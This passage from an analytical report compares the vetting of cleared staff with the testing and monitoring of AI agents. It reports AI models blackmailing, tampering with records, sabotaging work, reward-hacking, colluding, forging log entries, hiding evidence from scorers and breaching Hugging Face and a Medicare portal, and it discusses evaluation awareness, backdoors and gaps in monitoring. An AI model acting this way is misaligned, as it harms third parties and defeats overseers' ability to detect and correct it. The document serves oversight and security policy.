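Anthropic also varied the scenario and found that either the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models. When the researchers removed both, they found no harmful behaviour. In a second scenario, the model worked for a military contractor and a competitor asked it for secret blueprints. Models from every developer blackmailed people, leaked information or did something similar in at least some cases, often after direct orders not to.

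The researchers deliberately removed the honest alternatives. The emails implied that employees had already failed to persuade Kyle, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would agree with him. The scenario also revealed the affair just when that information would be useful. These conditions rarely occur together in real offices, and Anthropic says that models preferred ethical ways of achieving their goals when such ways were available.

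The 96 per cent figure is how often Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in one situation that researchers designed to produce failures, not the share of its users it would blackmail. Nobody knows how often similar situations arise at work. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time, although developers have since disclosed other kinds of incident. The experiment is still useful to a security officer because it shows that a model that normally refuses harmful requests may do serious harm under pressure, something few background investigations could establish about a person.

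Newer Claude models do much better on this test. Kutasov and colleagues report a blackmail rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no failures for Claude Opus 4.5. But when Lynch and colleagues wrote new scenarios, they found other problems in newer models. In one scenario, a company founder asked the model to help hide a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. The researchers warn against treating these figures as a ranking, because they developed the scenarios by testing them on particular models.

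### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether the Kyle scenario was real before acting. The model used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was a test.

Joe Needham and colleagues measured the ability more directly that year. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were tests. People had an accuracy index of 0.92 on this task. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which is about as accurate as laboratory polygraphs are at detecting lies.

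Lynch and colleagues counted how often models said, unprompted, that they might be in a test. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in five, and models from other companies in no more than two. Such counts miss any model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work about as often when it mentioned a possible test (seven of 12 runs) as when it didn't (four of eight). A model might also treat an obviously artificial scenario as fiction and play the villain. Kutasov and colleagues think something like this happened in the Kyle scenario, where Claude seemed to be continuing a dramatic story. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

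When Reyes prepares for a security interview, both she and the investigator know that she will be assessed. He expects her to be on her best behaviour and checks what she says against other evidence. Many AI evaluations, by contrast, succeed only if the model mistakes the test for ordinary work. They are more like the fake offer of escape that the FBI used to test Brian Kelley. Kelley reported the offer, as a loyal officer would, but a spy who saw through the trick would have reported it too, so his response could not show whether he was a spy.

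Preparing for a test also takes people time and effort. Cuban intelligence had to coach Ana Montes for the polygraph, whereas a model can learn about tests from published accounts that end up in its training data. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail experiment, so they could be sure the models had not read about it. Martin and Mercer recommend keeping evaluations of a system's values and its resistance to subversion private. That would help, but would make it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims.

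When a model behaves well in a test it recognises, the result provides little evidence of how it behaves when nothing suggests that anyone is checking. This does not prove that the model is acting in bad faith, since loyal employees also take more care when an inspector is in the room.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Suppose an agency runs a model through 3,000 realistic tasks and it never misbehaves. If the true failure rate per task is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The agency can work out the failure rate at which such a result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

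(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If the true failure rate were above about 0.1 per cent, the agency would probably have seen at least one failure, so it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below that. When the number of runs is large, dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
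|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's clean record in 20 runs of the fraud scenario is therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as 14 per cent. Even an upper limit of 0.1 per cent may not be reassuring, since it would allow up to 1,000 failures in a million tasks. An agency would need about 300,000 clean runs, more than it could ever put a person through, to show that failures are rarer than one in 100,000, the figure used earlier for spies among cleared workers.

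The calculation holds only for situations like those in the test. Llama 4 Maverick never used blackmail in Anthropic's original scenario, which puts the upper limit on its blackmail rate for that prompt at about 3 per cent. After the researchers added a little to the prompt, the rate was 12 per cent.

Tests can also miss faults that have rare triggers. Suppose a model always misbehaves when a particular phrase appears, and the phrase comes up once in 10,000 tasks. The chance of 3,000 clean runs is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent. The model would probably pass, but it would misbehave about 100 times in a million tasks. A foreign intelligence service that knew the phrase could make it misbehave every time. As with repeated reviews of a spy who has one good story, repeating the same test won't expose a fault that the test never triggers.

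### Rejecting people and retraining models

Agencies mostly select people rather than try to change them. If Reyes fails, the agency turns her down and considers someone else. The closest exception in this field is an airman who returns to nuclear duty after treatment for alcohol use disorder. Developers, by contrast, create a model's dispositions through training. When a model fails a test, they usually train it further and test it again.

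Retraining can remove a fault that selection could only avoid, but it also makes the next test result harder to interpret. Suppose retraining is equally likely to have changed the model's disposition or only its behaviour in that test. The model will pass a repeat of the test in either case, so by Bayes' rule the odds remain even. A new kind of test is more useful. If a model whose disposition has changed would pass it 95 per cent of the time, and a model whose disposition has not changed would pass it 40 per cent of the time, a pass raises the chance of a real change to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.2), or about 70 per cent.

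In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. In some cases, training the models on examples of their own misconduct taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they behaved better in tests while keeping the hidden behaviour.

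Unlike those researchers, Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, studied faults that nobody had planted. In 2025 they reported that training had cut the rate of covert misconduct by OpenAI's o3 model in their tests from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced misconduct. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests.

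Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of retraining Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs across three scenarios, including one involving blackmail. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system resisted very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the system in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and adding more such examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

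These examples still closely resembled the test. The researchers found that such training could produce good scores without much improvement in other situations, which makes misalignment harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this sort of training and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have it.

The researchers got better results from conversations in which a human user, not Claude, faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice. These conversations looked nothing like the test, yet they reduced misconduct as much as the larger set of test-like examples, using about one twenty-eighth as much text. The retrained model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised its answers to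 fit Anthropic's written principles, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent.

In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about those principles and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 per cent to 19 per cent, although few if any of the stories were about blackmail. The benefits also lasted through later training.

Improvement in situations unlike the training examples is the best available evidence that retraining has changed a disposition, but this evidence comes from a limited set of tests that Anthropic designed and ran on its own products. Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of zero does not rule out harmful behaviour in situations they have not tested.

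### Looking inside a model

Unlike a polygraph examiner, who has to infer lies from sweat and breathing, a developer can record all the numerical activity inside a model as it produces an answer. However, it is difficult to work out what the numbers mean.

Researchers can look for patterns in a model's internal activity that accompany a known behaviour. In 2024 Anthropic researchers examined the models with the hidden trigger and found that they could use a simple statistical measure of this activity to predict when the models were about to misbehave. The measure's accuracy index was above 0.99, far higher than any polygraph's. But the researchers had planted the fault, and one that arises by itself may not leave such a clear pattern.

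Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and observe how its behaviour changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's original scenario, but Lynch and colleagues report that the rate rose to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test. The model's perfect score apparently depended in part on recognising the test. Suppressing activity may disturb a model in other ways too, so 7 per cent is not necessarily its rate in real use.

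A newer method translates some of this activity into ordinary language. According to Graves, it suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview recognised tests more often than their output showed. In one case, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while its internal activity indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. The translation is partial and can be wrong, but, as Graves says, it gives investigators a second source of evidence when a model's own account may be misleading.

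In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether examiners could find a hidden objective in an AI model, a test similar to sending volunteers with invented histories through vetting. They trained a Claude model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then examined the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams that could study its internal activity and training data found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the result suggests that an agency should not rely on conversation alone to test a model.

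Buyers of commercial models often have little more access than the fourth team had. Graves argues that a government would find it hard to defend choosing not to inspect a trusted system when it could. An agency could make access for inspection a condition of purchase. It would also need to know whether the developer had used the same inspection methods during training, because adjusting a model until a warning pattern disappears may remove the pattern without removing the fault.

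### Whether a new version inherits the record

Reyes will still be the same person at her next review, even if her circumstances have changed, but a new version of a model may behave quite differently from its predecessor despite sharing its name and much of its training. Lynch and colleagues ran four successive versions of Claude Opus through the same scenarios, 20 times each.

| Version | Interfered with the experiment without permission, but said so | Tampered with company records |
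|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 |

Some of these differences could be due to chance, but the drop from 13 to two probably is not. The models also did not improve steadily. Opus 4.6 had more failures than Opus 4.5 in both scenarios, so an agency that relied on the older version's results when it upgraded could have increased its risk.

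Martin and Mercer warn that organisations may examine an upgrade less closely than the original system. Graves recommends repeating the checks whenever the training or mission changes, or a developer discovers a new kind of failure. AI systems would then be reviewed far more often than people with Top Secret clearances were under the old five-year cycle.

An agency can avoid some of this work by keeping the version it has tested, which will not run up debts or develop a grievance between reviews, as an employee might. But the same version can behave differently in a new job. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in one scenario when the AI system in it was not named Claude. An agency therefore needs to test the model with the name, instructions and tools it will have at work, and test it again when any of them changes.

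## Monitoring an AI system after it is trusted

An agency must keep monitoring a model after it passes its tests, because the model will face situations the tests didn't cover. The American armed forces already face this problem. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's AI platform, has more than 1.3 million users, and that the department also runs models on classified networks.

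### Two proposals for American agencies

A memorandum by Pistillo and three co-authors asks the government to extend its insider-risk programs to AI models. A model on a classified network has authorised access just as an employee does, and experiments have shown that models can misuse such access. But most official rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so a security office may have no duty to watch an AI system. Pistillo and two of the co-authors work at Apollo Research, which helped test OpenAI's o3 model for covert misconduct.

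Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in conditions like those of its job, then monitoring it continuously with tools that can block harmful actions. Other controls should prevent harm even if a model gets past the tests and the monitoring. Agencies should also decide in advance what conduct would disqualify a model, and how they would contain it, revoke its access and review the case.

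The memorandum does not list the disqualifying conduct, and such a list would be hard to write. Suppose an AI agent on Dana Reyes's project opens a payroll folder that it does not need. If Reyes had done this, an investigator could only ask her why, but the agency could have the AI agent repeat the task 100 times in a copy of the system. If the agent opened the folder in one of those runs, the agency might tighten the agent's permissions and keep using it, but if it did so in 60, the agency would have good reason to withdraw it.

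Graves is concerned that an agent could mislead an analyst without leaking anything, because an agent that prepares the analyst's morning brief chooses which reports to include and which to put first. She compares this to Israel's failure to foresee the attack of October 1973. Israeli intelligence had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations but discounted them because it assumed that Egypt would not attack without air superiority. An agent working from a mistaken assumption could leave out the reports that contradict that assumption.

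She proposes AI counterintelligence officers, who would work for the agency rather than the developer. They would hold clearances and know enough about AI to understand technical audits. They would track which AI agents had used which data and shaped which reports, look for changes in behaviour when the stakes were high, and recheck each model periodically. If a model proved unreliable, they would assess the damage. The developer can repair the model, but only the agency can work out which intelligence judgements it influenced and reopen them.

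That assessment would be difficult, because the finished brief doesn't show which reports an agent left out. The agency would need to have saved the original reports and the version of the model that read them. It could then give the same reports to a human analyst or a different model and compare the results. Nobody could run this check on Kim Philby, the Soviet spy who ran British intelligence's anti-Soviet section. He is Graves's clearest example of an insider close to the point where information becomes judgement.

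### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

Three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could cover and agreed seven questions with them,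 and it could redact non-public information.

The dates below come from the researchers and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents' messages and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security inquiry after an outage that the agents caused |
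| 8 July | Agents start communicating again after OpenAI has rebuilt the affected system |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |

OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in and six days after the victim stopped it. The company had an earlier chance in late May, but the people who led the July inquiry did not understand the significance of what another team had seen. Similarly, the Navy and Aaron Alexis's employer had each held part of the evidence.

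OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not this test. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is plausible, but a monitor will usually do better on an incident its designers have already studied.

The test was also harsher than ordinary use, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. The share of agents that took part therefore doesn't indicate how often an office assistant would do the same, but it does show how many copies can go wrong together when conditions are bad enough.

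### The Australian Medicare portal

After the July breach, OpenAI reviewed the records of billions of earlier agent runs and found more misconduct. In one case, an agent was looking for information about medical spending during an internal test. On 19 June, Australian time, it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

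| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it on or before 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency that runs Medicare | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the agency's staff noticing it | Almost 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office learning of it | Nine days |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The agent did see internal file names and statistics that were not public, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it had spent the weeks before its email "validating and investigating the facts". It sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which helps explain why nobody reacted at once.

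Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company should have warned the agency much sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The government is investigating why its own systems missed the intrusion and is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents.

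OpenAI had a record of the agent's actions for weeks before anyone read it, much as the FBI had a record of Robert Hanssen's searches. Reading such records afterwards is expensive. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised processors to search some 50 petabytes of data for misconduct. By then it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

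### Whether AI and human insiders are alike

Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. That is a reasonable description of the harm, since a leaked war plan does the same damage whether a person or a model leaked it, but it is much less accurate for the work of detecting and stopping an insider.

| Condition | Cleared person | AI system |
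|---|---|---|
| Actions at work | Many leave no record | Software can log nearly all of them |
| Speed | Reviewers can often keep up | Far faster than human reviewers |
| Life outside work | Debts, travel and arrests may give warnings | None |
| Penalties | Prison or dismissal may deter | May have no effect, or encourage concealment |
| Withdrawal of access | Usually affects one person, who keeps what he remembers | Can stop every copy at once |

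The memorandum suggests that AI models may currently be the greater risk, because agencies have programs for people but not for models. It also says that the government has dealt "successfully" with human insiders, which is hard to reconcile with Ames's nine years of spying and Hanssen's 21. The main recommendation does not depend on either claim. A security office needs to be responsible for monitoring AI systems even if they are quite unlike people.

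The main advantage in monitoring an AI system is that it works entirely through computers. Unlike most of the insiders in the Defense Department study described earlier, an agent cannot carry papers out in a bag, so its log can in principle be complete. In practice, only about 75 to 94 per cent of the activity of OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, an October 2026 report on a trial review by outside researchers.

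A log is also trustworthy only if the agent cannot change it. Wijk and colleagues studied about 1,300 records and found that agents had inserted false entries in about 7 per cent of them. The entries they noticed were small, obvious tests, though the researchers could have missed subtler ones. An agency should therefore keep its logs on a system the agent cannot reach, just as it would not let Reyes edit the record of her own downloads.

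Speed is harder to deal with. The agents' 70,000 messages and files over about five days averaged nearly ten a minute. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 73 eight-hour days to read them. On 11 July, the attack grew from one agent's discovery before dawn to the main subject of the agents' messages by late afternoon. An analyst who read each day's alerts the next morning would have been too late.

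When a monitor raises one of its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It eventually wants software to stop serious cases without waiting for a person. Treating employees this way would be harsh, because a false alarm can damage a career. Wrongly pausing an agent only delays its work, so an agency can act on weaker evidence. But if agents stop too often, the staff who depend on them will be tempted to turn the monitor off.

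Monitoring also requires ongoing computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 per cent of the amount used by the models being monitored, according to the Russian magazine Profil's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. A developer in a hurry may prefer to use that computing power for more training.

Continuous vetting looks for strains such as debt or divorce, so almost none of it applies to a model. But work can put a model under pressure too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July test, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. A monitor could therefore treat a long struggle with an impossible task as a warning sign, somewhat as an investigator treats debt. Neither sign is proof, since most people in debt never spy and most models that get stuck will do no harm.

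An agency can also learn from what other copies of a model have done. It learns little about Luis Ortega when a technician at another base steals a document, but if another copy of the same model breaks into a portal, every organisation that uses the model has reason to check its own copy. They need to hear about the incident quickly, and 12 weeks is too long.

Penalties are the least certain part of the comparison, since no one can imprison a model. The agents in July did care about their scores, and when they thought the scorer would disqualify them for cheating, many looked for ways to hide the evidence. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Monitoring a model's written reasoning also has limits. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising models for bad intentions in that reasoning led them to hide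 their intent.

### A copy as the second person

An agency that cannot read everything an AI agent does might have a second agent check the first, as the two-person rule requires of technicians. But two copies of one model have had the same training, so any fault it left in one is probably in the other. In terms of the earlier calculation, the correlation between them may be close to 1.

A second copy of a model can still help catch slips, because answers vary from one run to the next and it may notice a file that the first overlooked. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 wrong actions, 900 of them slips and 100 caused by a fault that all copies share. The figures for the two reviewers below are invented.

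| Reviewer | Slips missed | Acts from the shared fault missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the same model | 9 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 109 |
| A different, less capable model | 45 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 65 |

The copy misses a fifth as many slips as the different model but more wrong acts overall, and 100 of its 109 misses come from the shared fault. A different model is not fully independent either, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Anthropic's experiments also found harmful behaviour in models from every company it tested.

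The July breach gives some idea of how copies behave together. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack joined it. If OpenAI had paired those agents at random, both agents would have taken part in more than four out of five pairs. Nearly all of them were copies of one internal model, but they had also been exchanging messages for hours or days, so the figure reflects persuasion as well as a shared fault.

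OpenAI describes several agents that called the attack unethical and left, and a few that took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. It does not mention any that alerted a human. Another agent hesitated because it thought the attack went beyond its task. That doubt might have stopped it, but it continued after a fellow agent posted the word "GO", which it treated as authorisation. An agency that uses one agent to check another should give the checker a way to reach a person, and should not let either agent approve the other's exceptions.

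Copies of an AI system may also find it easier to conspire than people do. A technician who wants to recruit his partner has to find out whether she is willing, and she may report him to their commander. The agents often understood one another's cryptic messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were the same or similar models doing similar work. Some agents with identical tasks formed teams.

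The investigators ran into the same difficulty. They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI reviewers, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out about 5 per cent of the activity they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's software under an innocent description. The AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer rated the first as possibly too severe, partly because the other agents had approved the change. The investigators saw no sign that either reviewer had misled them on purpose. Their footnote on the case appears in readers' comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* at LessWrong, an online forum.

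### Withdrawing access

Cutting off an AI system's access works only if the system can't get around the block. In July, OpenAI's security staff revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the system they had misused, but by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. In theory, an agency can stop an AI system at once, without having to collect a badge or worry about what a dismissed employee remembers, as the CIA did with Edward Lee Howard. But stopping every copy also stops all the legitimate work the model was doing.

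OpenAI has withdrawn trust from its models in several ways since then.

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use internet tools | OpenAI reviewed and restored them one by one |
| July | The internal model behind most of the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it |
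| August | Some training, for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | The largest run was still on hold on 26 August |
| 20 September | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | They resumed on 1 October |
| September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved it |

The August pause was a response to the July breach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The September pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

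These decisions resemble the PRP in some respects. A certifying official can suspend Ortega because of a doubt and investigate afterwards, and under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, doubt is likewise a reason to stop. The treatment of the internal model was closer to decertification. GPT-6.1 Astra is more like a candidate whom the commander declines to certify, because the public never had access to it.

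A decertified airman's return to work depends on evidence that he has changed. OpenAI also changed how it trains its models, but it resumed work after 11 days mainly because it had changed their surroundings. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* quotes the company as saying that, given the current state of alignment research and of security, it should train its most advanced models "with no internet access". This is like letting Ortega return to the base but keeping him away from the missiles. The precaution is sensible because it doesn't require anyone to judge the model's intentions, but this also means the restart is not evidence that the model has become trustworthy.

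One LessWrong commenter worried that locking a model away might teach future models to avoid getting caught, much as airmen in the PRP avoid the clinic because they fear suspension. This is speculative, but models do learn from published accounts of how developers treat them.

The two systems also differ in who decides. Officials above Ortega's commander would review his removal and decide on his return. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart, although every day of delay cost it money. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported new weaknesses in its internal monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An agency that buys a model could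 avoid depending on the developer's judgement by keeping the power to suspend the model and requiring officers like those Graves proposes to approve its return.
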